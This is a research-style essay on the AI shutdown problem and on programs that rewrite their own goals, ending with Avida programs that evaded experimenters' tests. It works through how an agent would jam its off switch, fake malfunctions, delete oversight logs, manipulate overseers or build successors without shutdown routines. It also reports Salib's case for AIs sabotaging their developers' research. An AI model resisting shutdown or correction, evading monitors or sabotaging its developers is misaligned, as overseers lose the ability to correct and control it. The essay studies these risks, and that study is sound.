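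Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's goals shows much about the actual agent. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but he argues that this doesn't mean he avoided being one by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. He raises the same objection to Krakovna and Kramar, arguing that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if its training included none.

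Turner and colleagues had partly granted this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. So the disagreement is about how well training works. For self-improving programs, there is some evidence against Thorstad's optimism, since Shao and colleagues' coding agent lost much of its good conduct as it learned from its own notes.

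### Using up what the goal ignores

A program could also weaken oversight even if none of its aims concern its off switch. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions. The agent's goal assigns a value to the final state of each region, and the agent maximises the sum of these values. Acting in a region may require resources, and may also produce resources that the agent can use elsewhere.

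The scheduler might share a disk with a log that its developers use to inspect its work. Its goal counts only finished jobs, so the log has no value under that goal. Overwriting the log would not hinder any job and would free enough space for 20 more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that in such a case every optimal plan takes the resources. Even if the extra space were useless, some optimal plan would still take it, because the goal gives no reason not to. If the goal instead valued the log at up to 15 jobs, every optimal plan would still overwrite it to gain 20.

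Their toy example, the Bit Universe, consists of rows of zeros and ones. The agent can burn a bit for energy and use that energy to turn a 0 elsewhere into a 1. It wants as many ones as possible in the regions it values. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are enough zeros elsewhere to use the energy on, it burns every bit in that region or all but one. If it values the region, it rewrites the bits to suit its goal. Anyone who lived there and wanted a different pattern would lose out in both cases.

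Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer critics who expect powerful AI systems to trade with people or leave them alone. In the model, an agent trades only while it gains more by trading than by taking resources. But the agent is a perfect optimiser, and they say the model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave this way. The theorem identifies edits that would benefit a program that improves by trial and error, but it doesn't show whether the program will find them.

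Self-preservation fits badly into a model that places the agent outside the world it acts on. The modeller has to add "death" by hand, for example by stipulating that the agent's actions stop having any effect once some region of the world enters a certain state. A self-improving program's code, however, is a file in the world, which the program can edit like any other.

### Thornley's three actions

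Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem concerns an agent with three options that differ only in how likely they make a press. The agent can leave the button alone, in which case it expects a press with a probability of, say, 30%. It can also try to prevent the press, which lowers the probability to 5%, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to 90%.

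The theorem rests on six assumptions, which are easy to put into words:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- Moving probability between two prospects it is indifferent between leaves it indifferent.
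- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
- It does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the pressing, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause it. The three actions change only the probability that the agent is stopped rather than carrying on, so any preference between those two outcomes is enough to determine which action it chooses.

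An agent could avoid this by having no such preference, but Thornley argues in a second theorem that agents discriminating enough to be useful will often have one. His third theorem is that patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept larger losses. This creates a conflict between safety and usefulness, since long tasks require patience. His results cover more agents than the earlier theorems of Soares and colleagues, which apply to agents that maximise expected utility.

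Thornley treats the assumptions as a list of places to look for a solution, because an agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of them. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad looks for a solution in the last assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running, but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. An urgent request to shut down also gives the system reason to think that its next actions might do serious harm.

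Thornley argued that it would be hard to train a system to be averse to tampering with its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that developers need this training only if the system otherwise cares so little about people that it would cause a catastrophe even after being asked to stop. His answer is stronger for catastrophes than for the ordinary stops that a self-improving program would face. When developers pause a scheduler for a routine inspection or replace it with a cheaper model, the request gives it no reason to think its jobs are causing harm, so it would comply only if it respected the request itself.

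Concern for people's welfare might not be enough either. Clark points out that the people who can stop a system are usually a tiny fraction of the people it serves. Suppose a program maximises the total welfare of a million users, and ten developers hold the off switch. Even if manipulating those ten destroyed all their welfare, the total would fall by only 0.001%. If avoiding interruption let the program raise the total by 1%, manipulating them would increase total welfare. The calculation assumes that welfare can be added up, that only the ten developers are harmed, and that the program sees no value in their corrections. Clark considers the last assumption the most important to break, because a program that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes has a reason to leave them in charge.

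### Making the program indifferent

Soares and colleagues set out four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should repair safety measures that break, or at least report the damage. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself and creates new systems.

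Like Omohundro, they distrust simple penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because a program that still gains from resisting would search for a way around them. They consider code that runs such a search dangerous even if the search fails. They want a program that has no incentive to resist.

In one formal model of shutdown, the program acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the program acts again. If nobody presses the button, the program pursues its ordinary goal. If someone does, it receives a fixed payoff for shutting down, and the difficulty is deciding how large that payoff should be.

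Suppose a scheduler will finish 1,000 jobs unless it is stopped, in which case it finishes none, and it expects someone to press its shutdown button with a probability of 30%. Leaving the button alone is worth 700 plus 0.3 times the payoff for being shut down. Jamming the button uses the time of 5 jobs but guarantees the other 995, so the scheduler jams it if the payoff is below about 983. It could also fake a malfunction, which loses 5 jobs if it keeps running but raises the probability of a press to 90%. Faking a malfunction is worthwhile if the payoff is above about 1,001. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form. They add that a program with too high a payoff might do deliberate harm so that its programmers stop it.

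At a payoff of 1,000, the program gets as much from a press as from carrying on, so it has no reason to use either trick. But if half the company's computers break down and only 500 jobs remain possible, the same payoff gives it a reason to fake a malfunction. The payoff therefore has to match what the program could still achieve. This is the idea behind utility indifference, which Armstrong (2010) introduced with the example of a guard whose finger rests on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system at the first sign of betrayal. An ordinary goal-seeking system would try to take control of the detonator or the guard. Armstrong suggested making the system indifferent to whether it is destroyed.

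Perfect compensation removes the program's incentive to resist shutdown, but gives it no incentive to keep the shutdown button connected. If a press is always worth exactly as much to the program as no press, whatever it has done beforehand, then the program evaluates every action by what it achieves when nobody presses the button. The shutdown routine is useful only when somebody does, so the program will delete the routine if that frees enough memory for one more job.

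The same flaw affects successors. When an indifferent scheduler writes a new version of itself, it designs that version for the case in which nobody presses the button. In that case, a version without a shutdown routine does at least as well. *Utility indifference*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, says a solution succeeds only if the system prefers to keep its switch even when it can modify itself. Soares and colleagues reported in 2015 that no proposal yet met all their requirements.

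Mao (2026), in *Existential Indifference*, proposes an agent that values its own existence only insofar as it helps achieve its goal. This definition is a weak safeguard because the planning scheduler already satisfies it, yet disables its switch purely to complete the extra jobs. Mao accepts that an agent may correctly judge that its goal needs it running, "and act accordingly". Most of the protection would therefore have to come from a separate constraint, which is meant to stop the agent from reasoning about its own existence at all. Mao also scored 600 texts written by language models for signs of accepting an ending, and shifted the scores by further training. These scores measure language and don't show whether a model would leave a switch alone.

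### Wanting to be switched off

In the model of Soares and colleagues, giving shutdown too high a payoff is a mistake. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein and Robinson, 2024) deliberately proposes something close to this. An AI system whose final goal is to be shut down will switch itself off if it escapes human control. The shutdown would also alert developers to an ability they had not known about.

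*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model in which shutdown has zero reward and every other state has a negative reward. If the optimal agent can reach its own shutdown button, it shuts down at once, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. To get any work from it, developers would have to keep the button out of reach until the agent had finished its task. The agent would then have a motive to manipulate them into pressing the button sooner, as Soares and colleagues had warned. Goldstein and Robinson think this manipulation problem is not so serious.

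Whether a successor would inherit the goal depends on what counts as shutdown. If the program's goal is only to end its own process, a copy could keep running without conflicting with that goal, and the program might write one to persuade its developers that they no longer need the original. Carey and Everitt avoid this gap in their formal version of the shutdown problem by counting a system as shut down only when any subagents it has created have also shut down. A program that aimed for shutdown in this sense would have reason to make its successors easy to stop, or to create none.

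### Deferring to someone who knows better

Another approach gives the program a reason to value having a person who can switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot's goal is to satisfy its human's preferences, but it is unsure what they are. The robot moves first and can carry out its plan without asking, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether the plan goes ahead.

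Suppose a robot's plan is worth +10 to the human with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. Acting without asking is then worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A reliable human allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human will stop the plan if it is bad by the robot's own standard.

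The result changes if the robot is sure of itself or the human is unreliable. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, and the human wrongly stops it one time in ten, deferring is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. More generally, let p be the robot's probability that the plan is good, and let e be the human's error rate, the same for good and bad plans. Then

acting is worth 20p − 10, and deferring is worth 10p − 10e.

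Deferring is better than acting when the human's error rate, e, is smaller than 1 − p, the probability the robot assigns to its plan being bad. A robot that is 60% confident in its plan will defer to a human who errs less than 40% of the time, but a robot that is 95% confident will defer only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's rationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The result holds under several models of human error. The paper recommends against building AI systems on learning methods that ignore uncertainty.

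Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about goals would be enough. Such uncertainty protects the switch only against mistakes that the system considers possible. They imagine programmers who tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it to learn what causes that satisfaction. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. It is unsure what causes satisfaction but has no doubt that satisfaction is the right measure, so it would not treat objections to that measure as corrections.

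A self-improving program could also stop deferring to people. The robot defers because the human knows something it does not. If each version predicts people's wishes better than the last while the developers' error rate stays the same, some version will do better by acting without asking. A cautious robot might still pass the off switch on to its successor, but only if it expected the successor to need correcting too.

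*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) adds a shutdown instruction to a game of this kind. The robot can follow the instruction, override it or defer, and it must be designed so that blocking a shutdown is always the worse choice. The "non-Archimedean utilities" of the title are values that no amount of some other good can outweigh. A scheduler that counts disobedience as a loss of 500 jobs disobeys when 895 are at stake, while one that gives obedience strict priority never does. A drawback of strict priority is that if any job carried even a tiny risk of later disobedience, no number of finished jobs could justify taking that risk.

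### Preferences with gaps

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent must either prefer one of two options or be exactly indifferent between them. People often do neither. Someone torn between becoming a teacher or a nurse may remain torn even if the teaching salary rises by ten pounds a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the raise would have made them prefer teaching. Thornley calls a lack of preference that persists after such a small improvement a "preferential gap".

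The difference between indifference and a preferential gap affects whether a program resists being shut down. Suppose the scheduler were exactly indifferent between stopping now with 100 jobs done and running on to finish 1,000. If it then found a way to finish 1,001, it would prefer to run on, and by Thornley's first theorem it would try to prevent the button from being pressed. A useful program finds such improvements all the time. If the scheduler had a preferential gap instead, the extra job would not make it prefer to run on.

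The proposal is therefore to give the agent preferences only between histories of the same length. It prefers finishing 120 jobs in an hour to 100 in an hour, but has no preference between 120 jobs in an hour and 2,000 in a day. If it jammed the button, it would finish slightly fewer jobs at every length, and otherwise only the probability of each length would change. The agent gains nothing from that change, so it leaves the button alone. Clark acknowledges that the argument from settled goals does not apply to this agent, since a single number can no longer represent all its preferences.

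Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested the idea in a 2026 experiment that Thorstad describes. They trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds with a button that made the game last longer. They scored an agent as "neutral" if it spread its choices evenly over the possible game lengths, and as "useful" if it collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length it chose. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

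Thorstad objects to this definition of usefulness. If the short game offers 1 coin and the long game 10, a neutral agent plays each half the time and collects 5.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 10. Both get a perfect score for usefulness, because each does as well as possible in the games it plays. If the long game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Thorstad calls this loss of performance a safety tax, and thinks developers should find out how likely agents are to resist shutdown before accepting it.

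Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. One can also defend the loss because it arises only when the agent itself could decide how long to run, and developers who want a longer run can arrange one. This defence is weaker for a program that should keep itself running without help, such as one that must recover from a crash at night to keep a hospital's records available.

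Thornley leaves successors out of his definition of the problem, and notes that corrigibility in the sense of Soares and colleagues requires more. This gap could be serious. Suppose a history ends when the original program stops. An hour in which the program finishes 100 jobs then has the same length as an hour in which it also writes a successor that keeps working, so the program is allowed to prefer one to the other. If its goal covers jobs finished after it stops, it prefers to write the successor, and to write it without an off switch. Ending a history only when the last successor stops would close this loophole, much as Carey and Everitt's definition does for shutdown.

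The safety tax also puts neutral versions at a disadvantage when a selection rule decides which versions survive. Suppose an archive holds three neutral versions, which collect 55% of the available coins, and one that has lost its neutrality and collects all of them. If none has offspring yet, the selection formula in *Hyperagents* gives the version without neutrality a 64% chance of being the next parent and each neutral version a 12% chance. Neutrality can therefore disappear even if no version favours a longer game. Scoring each version only against the best result for the length it chose would remove the disadvantage, but random edits could still erase the neutrality. To make selection favour neutral versions, the developers would have to include neutrality in the score.

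## Models of a program that can rewrite its own goal

A program that can edit all of its code can also edit the part that sets its goal. The chess robot in Omohundro's argument would leave its goal unchanged, because a robot with another goal would win fewer games. Formal models show when that reasoning holds. They also raise the possibility that a program trying to keep its goal has reason not to improve itself, if a large change might alter the goal by accident.

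### Rewriting only after a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with two parts. One works on the task and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs, using axioms about the hardware, the program's own code, how the environment responds, and the utility function. In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the program's life.

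The proof searcher looks for a replacement program and a proof that switching to it now gives more expected utility than continuing to search. Once it finds both, the machine runs the replacement, which may overwrite anything, including the proof searcher. Because the proof must compare switching with further search, the machine does not automatically switch at the first small gain. If switching now would gain 10 units, but another hour of searching would probably find a switch worth 50, the claim that switching now is better is false, and the machine keeps searching.

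The machine may even replace its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one. This requirement protects its goal only to the extent that its proofs are sound.

In this design, the machine has a reason to preserve itself because, as Schmidhuber notes, it can increase its sum of future rewards by taking actions that prolong its life. The machine could also remove oversight. Schmidhuber's example of an edit that should be easy to prove useful is doubling the speed of a subroutine. If a daily inspection took up computing time and the axioms did not mention how developers react to a missed inspection, it might be just as easy to prove that deleting the inspection saves time.

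Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, and a better theorem prover would not be enough to build one. To prove that an edit raises expected reward, the machine needs axioms that describe how its environment responds. Programmers can write these axioms for a small puzzle, but could hardly write them for a company's computers and the people who use them. Much of a modern self-improving program's behavior also depends on a language model's weights, and nobody knows how to prove what changing them will do.

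The search is slow as well. Schmidhuber's initial version tries small proof-writing programs and gives longer ones less time. If it builds them from a set of 50 instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 50²⁰, or 10³⁴, of the time. At a billion billion steps a second, the search could take hundreds of millions of years to run that program's first step. The machine can replace this search with a faster one, but only after proving that the replacement is better.

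Some obstacles are logical. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited time would miss some real improvements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no program can correctly certify every improvement to every program. Such results use self-reference. For example, an edited program could run the certifier on itself, then do the task badly if the certifier approves and well if it does not, so either verdict would be wrong. A certifier can avoid such errors by approving only what it can prove, as the Gödel machine does, but it then misses the improvements it cannot prove.

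If a successor will also improve itself by proof, the original program has to trust conclusions that the successor has not yet drawn. According to Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if this is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. So a program cannot approve a successor on the grounds that whatever the successor proves in the same system will be true. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, points to research on "tiling agents", which looks for other reasons for a program to trust a successor it cannot fully simulate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, named after Schmidhuber's design, avoids this problem by testing its edits instead of proving anything about them.

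### Three ways of valuing the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) leave out the search for proofs and ask what an agent would do if it could change itself in any way at any time. This assumption exaggerates the abilities of real programs. Each action in their model has two parts: something the agent does in the world, and a choice of the utility function or policy (a rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step.

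One example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that gives the top score whatever happens.

The scheduler could do something similar. Suppose its present goal, which counts finished jobs, yields 0.6 a step. It could rewrite the goal to count jobs it has merely opened. That would score 1.0 a step by the new measure but only 0.1 by the present one, since few jobs would get finished. As in the model, the scheduler gives later steps less weight, here nine-tenths of the weight of the step before. A steady score of x a step is then worth

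x + 0.9x + 0.81x + … = 10x.

The scheduler's behavior depends on which goal it uses to judge the future and how it predicts its own later actions. A hedonistic agent judges each future step by the goal it will have at that step. An ignorant agent judges by its present goal, but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, however it modifies itself. A realistic agent also judges by its present goal, but predicts that its rewritten self will pursue the rewritten goal.

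| Agent | Value it expects if it keeps the goal | Value it expects if it rewrites the goal | Choice | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites | Protects an empty score |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps | Resists correction |

In the dispute over means-rationality, the agent that scores each state by the goal it has in that state is hedonistic. The ignorant agent is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching to an easier one, so nothing prevents it from rewriting its goal or breaking its own code.

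A hedonistic scheduler that has rewritten its goal may have a strong reason to protect itself, because developers who notice the change will try to reverse it. In the worst case that Everitt and colleagues describe, the agent cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score. They add that other hedonistic agents might be indifferent to shutdown, but leave the exact conditions open. Much probably depends on how the new goal scores the time after shutdown. For example, a function that gives the top score to every possible future also gives it to futures in which the agent is off, so the agent would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown.

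### What the proof of goal preservation requires

Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent never changes itself into a version that does worse by its original goal, provided three conditions hold. The agent must start with the best possible policy for that goal. It must know which of its actions change itself and what those changes do. Its goal and its beliefs about the world must not depend on the changes themselves, so that a change matters only through what the agent does afterwards.

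Hibbard published an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) for an agent that edits itself only when it strictly gains by doing so. An ignorant agent would also satisfy that result, because it never expects to gain from an edit. The later theorem covers realistic agents regardless of how they break ties.

The agent may still edit its code in ways that don't make it worse at achieving its original goal, such as computing the same moves faster. These edits could include deleting a shutdown routine that the agent never expects anyone to use.

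The theorem also doesn't rule out an agent tampering with the information its goal relies on. A chess program could keep its utility function and alter the software that reports who won. Omohundro gives the related example of a robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can increase the number directly without playing chess.

Real programs do not start with the best possible policy, and they can misjudge their own edits. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, prove that a learner can make tasks unlearnable for itself through edits that are rational by its own utility function, if those edits let its models grow more flexible without limit. A flexible enough model can fit any data it has seen and still fail to predict new cases. They propose accepting an edit only if it improves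 results on separate validation data and keeps the model's flexibility under a fixed cap.

Besides the memory-saving and revenge cases, Omohundro's exceptions to goal preservation include a system whose utility is the total future time during which its stored utility function is zero. This system does best by overwriting that function with zero, though Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build it. All three cases fall outside the model of Everitt and colleagues. The system's utility depends on the edit itself, the desire for revenge works only because an opponent sees the edit and responds to it, and the model has no penalty for using memory.

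A more practical case is similar to the revenge case. Suppose developers can read the scheduler's goal and will switch the scheduler off unless the goal gives weight to their wishes. Keeping the present goal is then worth almost nothing. With a mixed goal, the scheduler might still finish 0.4 jobs a step, which is worth 4 by the present measure, so a realistic scheduler would adopt it. Unlike a mere promise to respect the developers' wishes, the mixed goal would outlast the threat, because the scheduler would then judge further edits by that goal.

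Without such a threat, a realistic agent has reason to resist its developers. Giving the scheduler a goal under which it would finish only 0.1 jobs a step would lower its expected value from 6 to 1. It would give up as much as 5 in expected value to prevent the change, even if the old goal was a mistake. Everitt and colleagues expect this resistance but do not model it, because only the agent changes its goal in their model.

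They also warn that if a realistic agent learns its goal from people by replacing one utility function with the next, it would rather rewrite itself to stop learning. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem because its goal, satisfying its human's preferences, stays the same while its beliefs about those preferences change.

### Whether a program would want to improve at all

Omohundro thought it hopeless to try to keep capable systems from improving themselves. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Salib argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. People have reason to fear a much more capable AI, because they do not know how to give it their goals and it may compete with them for resources. Salib thinks an AI is in the same position when it considers making a more capable one.

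Salib calls the original AI1 and the improved version AI2. Suppose AI1 gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, and gives AI2 a copy of that objective. AI2 then gets credit only for its own clips, so the two compete for metal, and AI2 is more capable. AI1 could avoid this by having both work towards a shared score, or by altering its own code so that only one program exists. He argues that neither is enough, because what an AI has learned to pursue may differ from the score it was trained on, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

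In one experiment he cites, an AI received a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key increased its reward. The researchers then put it in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, and it still gathered all the keys before opening the last chest. AI1 might likewise have come to value bending metal into clips. AI2, trained on the same score, might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. AI2 would then make more clips but still be a failure by AI1's standard.

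In Salib's account, whether an AI refrains from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and giving a successor its own goal. He expects recognising the risk to come first, since ordinary people can follow the argument, and passing on a goal to come last, since no one has solved that problem even for human goals. An AI at roughly human level would therefore stop improving itself until it could pass on its goal, which would give people time to solve the problem first.

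Salib says little about how much AI1 stands to gain. Suppose AI1 achieves 0.6 a step by its own measure, a successor that shares its goal would achieve 0.9, and one that does not would leave it with 0.1. Building the successor is then worthwhile if the chance that it shares the goal, q, satisfies

0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) > 0.6,

which means q must be above 62.5%. If a faithful successor would achieve 6 a step, ten times as much as AI1, a chance of 8.5% is enough. The human comparison has the same gap, since people who know the risks of powerful AI may build it anyway for the benefits. AI1 would hold back only if its goal left little to gain, or if it were very averse to risk.

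### Small edits, checks and selection rules

A program could make many improvements without creating a separate agent, such as moving to faster processors, adding a calculator or tidying its search code. Salib discusses problems with two methods that look easy, copying and faster hardware. Exact copies of AI1 would share its goal, but if that goal is to maximise the metal that AI1 itself bends, each copy would count only the metal it bends itself. A program running thousands of times faster would face different choices and might develop different priorities. These concerns have some force for drastic changes, but very little for adding a calculator. A program could also delete each copy as soon as it had finished its task.

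If each edit has a 1% chance of altering a program's goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 edits. But the program might accept that risk. If each edit also raises its output by 5% and the gains compound, 100 edits multiply output by about 131. On average, a 37% chance of that is worth far more than keeping the present output for certain. So a program that judges everything by its present goal may knowingly make edits that will probably change that goal.

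Salib accepts that an AI able to give a successor its own goal could improve safely, by its own standards. The AI may not need to be certain that the successor shares its goal. Suppose AI1 thinks a successor has a 40% chance of sharing its goal, which is too low for the first example above. It runs a test that every successor with its goal passes and nine in ten of the others fail. A successor that passes has an 87% chance of sharing AI1's goal, which is more than enough. But a more capable successor might recognise the test and pass it whatever its goal is, and AI1 would then learn nothing from the result.

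A program can most easily check whether an edit changes its goal when the goal is a separate piece of code, as in the model of Everitt and colleagues, because it can compare the old and new versions directly. Salib considers goals that training has spread across billions of weights, where neither people nor programs can yet read them reliably. The programs in *Hyperagents* fit neither description well because they rewrite their code and prompts around a language model that stays the same. Any goals the model has therefore remain after an edit, but the model's behavior can still change, as happened with Shao and colleagues' coding agent.

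Salib's argument mostly fails when a selection rule decides which versions become parents. He sets aside improvement through outside selection as a fluke, less reliable than deliberate research, and says that he is discussing rational agents working towards their goals. But selection drives many of the self-improving programs that researchers have built. A version that refused to write a changed copy of itself would leave no descendants. Under the formula in *Hyperagents*, it would be more likely to be chosen as a parent again because it had no offspring. It would slow the process by wasting rounds, but other versions would continue it.

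The evaluator that the rule uses then matters more than any version's preferences. Suppose an archive holds four schedulers, none with offspring. Three score 0.6, and the fourth has switched to counting opened jobs. If the developers' fixed evaluator counts finished jobs, the fourth scores 0.1 and has less than a 1% chance of being the next parent. If each version brings its own evaluator, the fourth scores 1.0 and has about a 60% chance. With a fixed evaluator, the loop keeps the original goal, much as a realistic agent would. With an editable one, it behaves like a hedonistic agent. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls changes in the criteria for judging updates "evaluator drift" and notes that a biased fixed evaluator can also distort selection.

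Before any selection rule applies, people must decide to start the process. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, reports that AI companies are beginning to pursue recursive self-improvement, and models their choice as a game between two developers. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to each developer. If the damage from two processes adds up and r is 3/4, each developer gains by starting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither started. If a second process adds no damage and r is 3/2, each should start only if the other does. An AI's reluctance would matter in either game only if the AI could act on it.

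Conitzer also asked a commercial AI system to train a small language model from scratch and then improve it. The system did both readily, trying many kinds of improvements. This is weak evidence against Salib's argument, because such a small model was no threat to the system that made it.

If a capable program did have Salib's reasons to avoid improvement and its developers tried to improve it anyway, it would have a motive to obstruct them. Salib suggests that AIs might corrupt researchers' data, put bugs in their code, damage hardware or produce misleading results. He presents this sabotage as a way humanity could be saved from superintelligence. But a program that sabotages its replacement is preserving itself against its developers, and it would have the same motive to sabotage retraining meant to make it safer.

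### Whether any goal survives many rounds

A more sweeping argument is that no mechanism can preserve a program's values through repeated improvement. A less capable version builds the safeguard, which then has to hold against more capable versions. A later version might satisfy the safeguard without preserving the values, for example by leaving the file that contains the goal unchanged but feeding it simulated data. Small errors could also build up unnoticed, as mutations do; on this view, mammals did not keep the values of their fish ancestors. A program that foresaw these problems would have less reason to improve itself.

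Even with imperfect safeguards, a program can keep its goal through any number of rewrites if the risk of losing it falls fast enough. If the risk stays at 1% per rewrite, the program will almost certainly lose its goal eventually. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves each time, the total never exceeds 2%. The dispute is therefore about whether a program's ability to check its successors grows faster than the successors become hard to check, and neither side has shown which to expect. The comparison with evolution helps little, because natural selection did not favor animals for keeping their ancestors' values. A successor also has a hidden goal to defend only if an edit has already gone wrong.

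Results from trained models give the pessimists some support. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments on self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own outputs. Models that were aligned at the start could become misaligned over repeated rounds, even though they learned from their own safe answers. Inspecting the first model would not have revealed a problem. These models did not choose their own training, so the experiments leave open whether a program that tried to keep its values would do better.

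*SAHOO* (2026) describes a method that tries to control such drift by measuring how a system changes over successive improvement cycles, using signs such as shifts in vocabulary. The method uses calibration data to set how much change to allow. Vocabulary is a rough guide to goals, since a model's wording and its goals can each change without the other. If a monitor allows a 5% change from one version to the next, a system that shifts by 2% in the same direction each time will pass every check, even after it has moved far from where it began. Comparing every version with the original would catch this.

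The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement* treats the proofs about goal preservation as conditional results for idealised agents. It leaves open whether similar guarantees would last when systems built on language models revise their own improvement mechanism many times. If the revised mechanism chooses the next successors, developers have to recheck whatever they had established about the old one.

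Drift and goal preservation can also combine. A realistic agent judges each edit by its current goal, which may differ from its original one. If an error changes the goal in the twentieth version, that version will have the same reason to defend the altered goal as the first had to defend the original, including against developers who try to change it back. They can restore a stored copy of the first version only if the program cannot delete the copy or stop them from restoring it.

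## Evolved programs that escaped their experimenters' checks

Researchers have evolved computer programs for decades, and some of those programs came to avoid the checks meant to limit them. They were short pieces of code that changed at random, so they could not have avoided the checks by reasoning about means and ends.

### What evolution requires

Evolution needs copying, variation among the copies, and differences in how many copies each one leaves. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, take this list from the philosopher Daniel Dennett and note that it does not mention DNA. A computer can copy a data structure, change a few elements at random, and let some of the results leave more copies than others. The variation need not be random, so the programs in *Hyperagents* also meet the conditions, even though a language model writes their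 changes deliberately.

Researchers can set up the competition in two ways. In the first, they score each program with a fitness function and breed from the best. To evolve a walking robot, for example, they might score each program by how far its robot walks before it falls. The fitness function is therefore an evaluator, and a program's survival depends entirely on its score. In the second, open competition, nobody sets a target. The programs copy themselves and compete for processor time and memory, and any trait that leaves more surviving copies becomes more common, which can include anything that keeps a program from being deleted.

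### The programs that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran his experiment in Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves in open competition. Avida runs a program's code faster if the program performs certain tasks, so that program also copies itself faster. Ofria was studying how such programs withstand high mutation rates, and he wanted to separate the benefit of performing tasks from the benefit of having code that tolerates harmful mutations. To do this, he tried to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster.

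Whenever a mutation occurred, one experimenter's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. The system deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent, and otherwise left it in the population. This should have stopped copying rates from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to rise again.

Ofria found that he had been giving the programs the same inputs in every test. Some had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed not to copy in the test even though they copied faster than their ancestors in the population. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

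The deletion rule explains why. It removed mutants that were fast in the test, so the only faster mutants that survived were those that were slow in the test and fast in the population. Mutants that were slow in both places also passed, but they gained no advantage. Mutants that were slow only in the test may have been very rare, but a lineage that leaves 10% more copies per generation than its rivals can grow from one program in ten thousand to half the population in about 97 generations. One would therefore expect a long flat period followed by a rise.

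To escape the check, a program needed only code whose effect depended on the input, and an input that reliably differed between the test and ordinary running. Ofria had introduced that difference by accident. The program did not need to represent the test or the experimenter.

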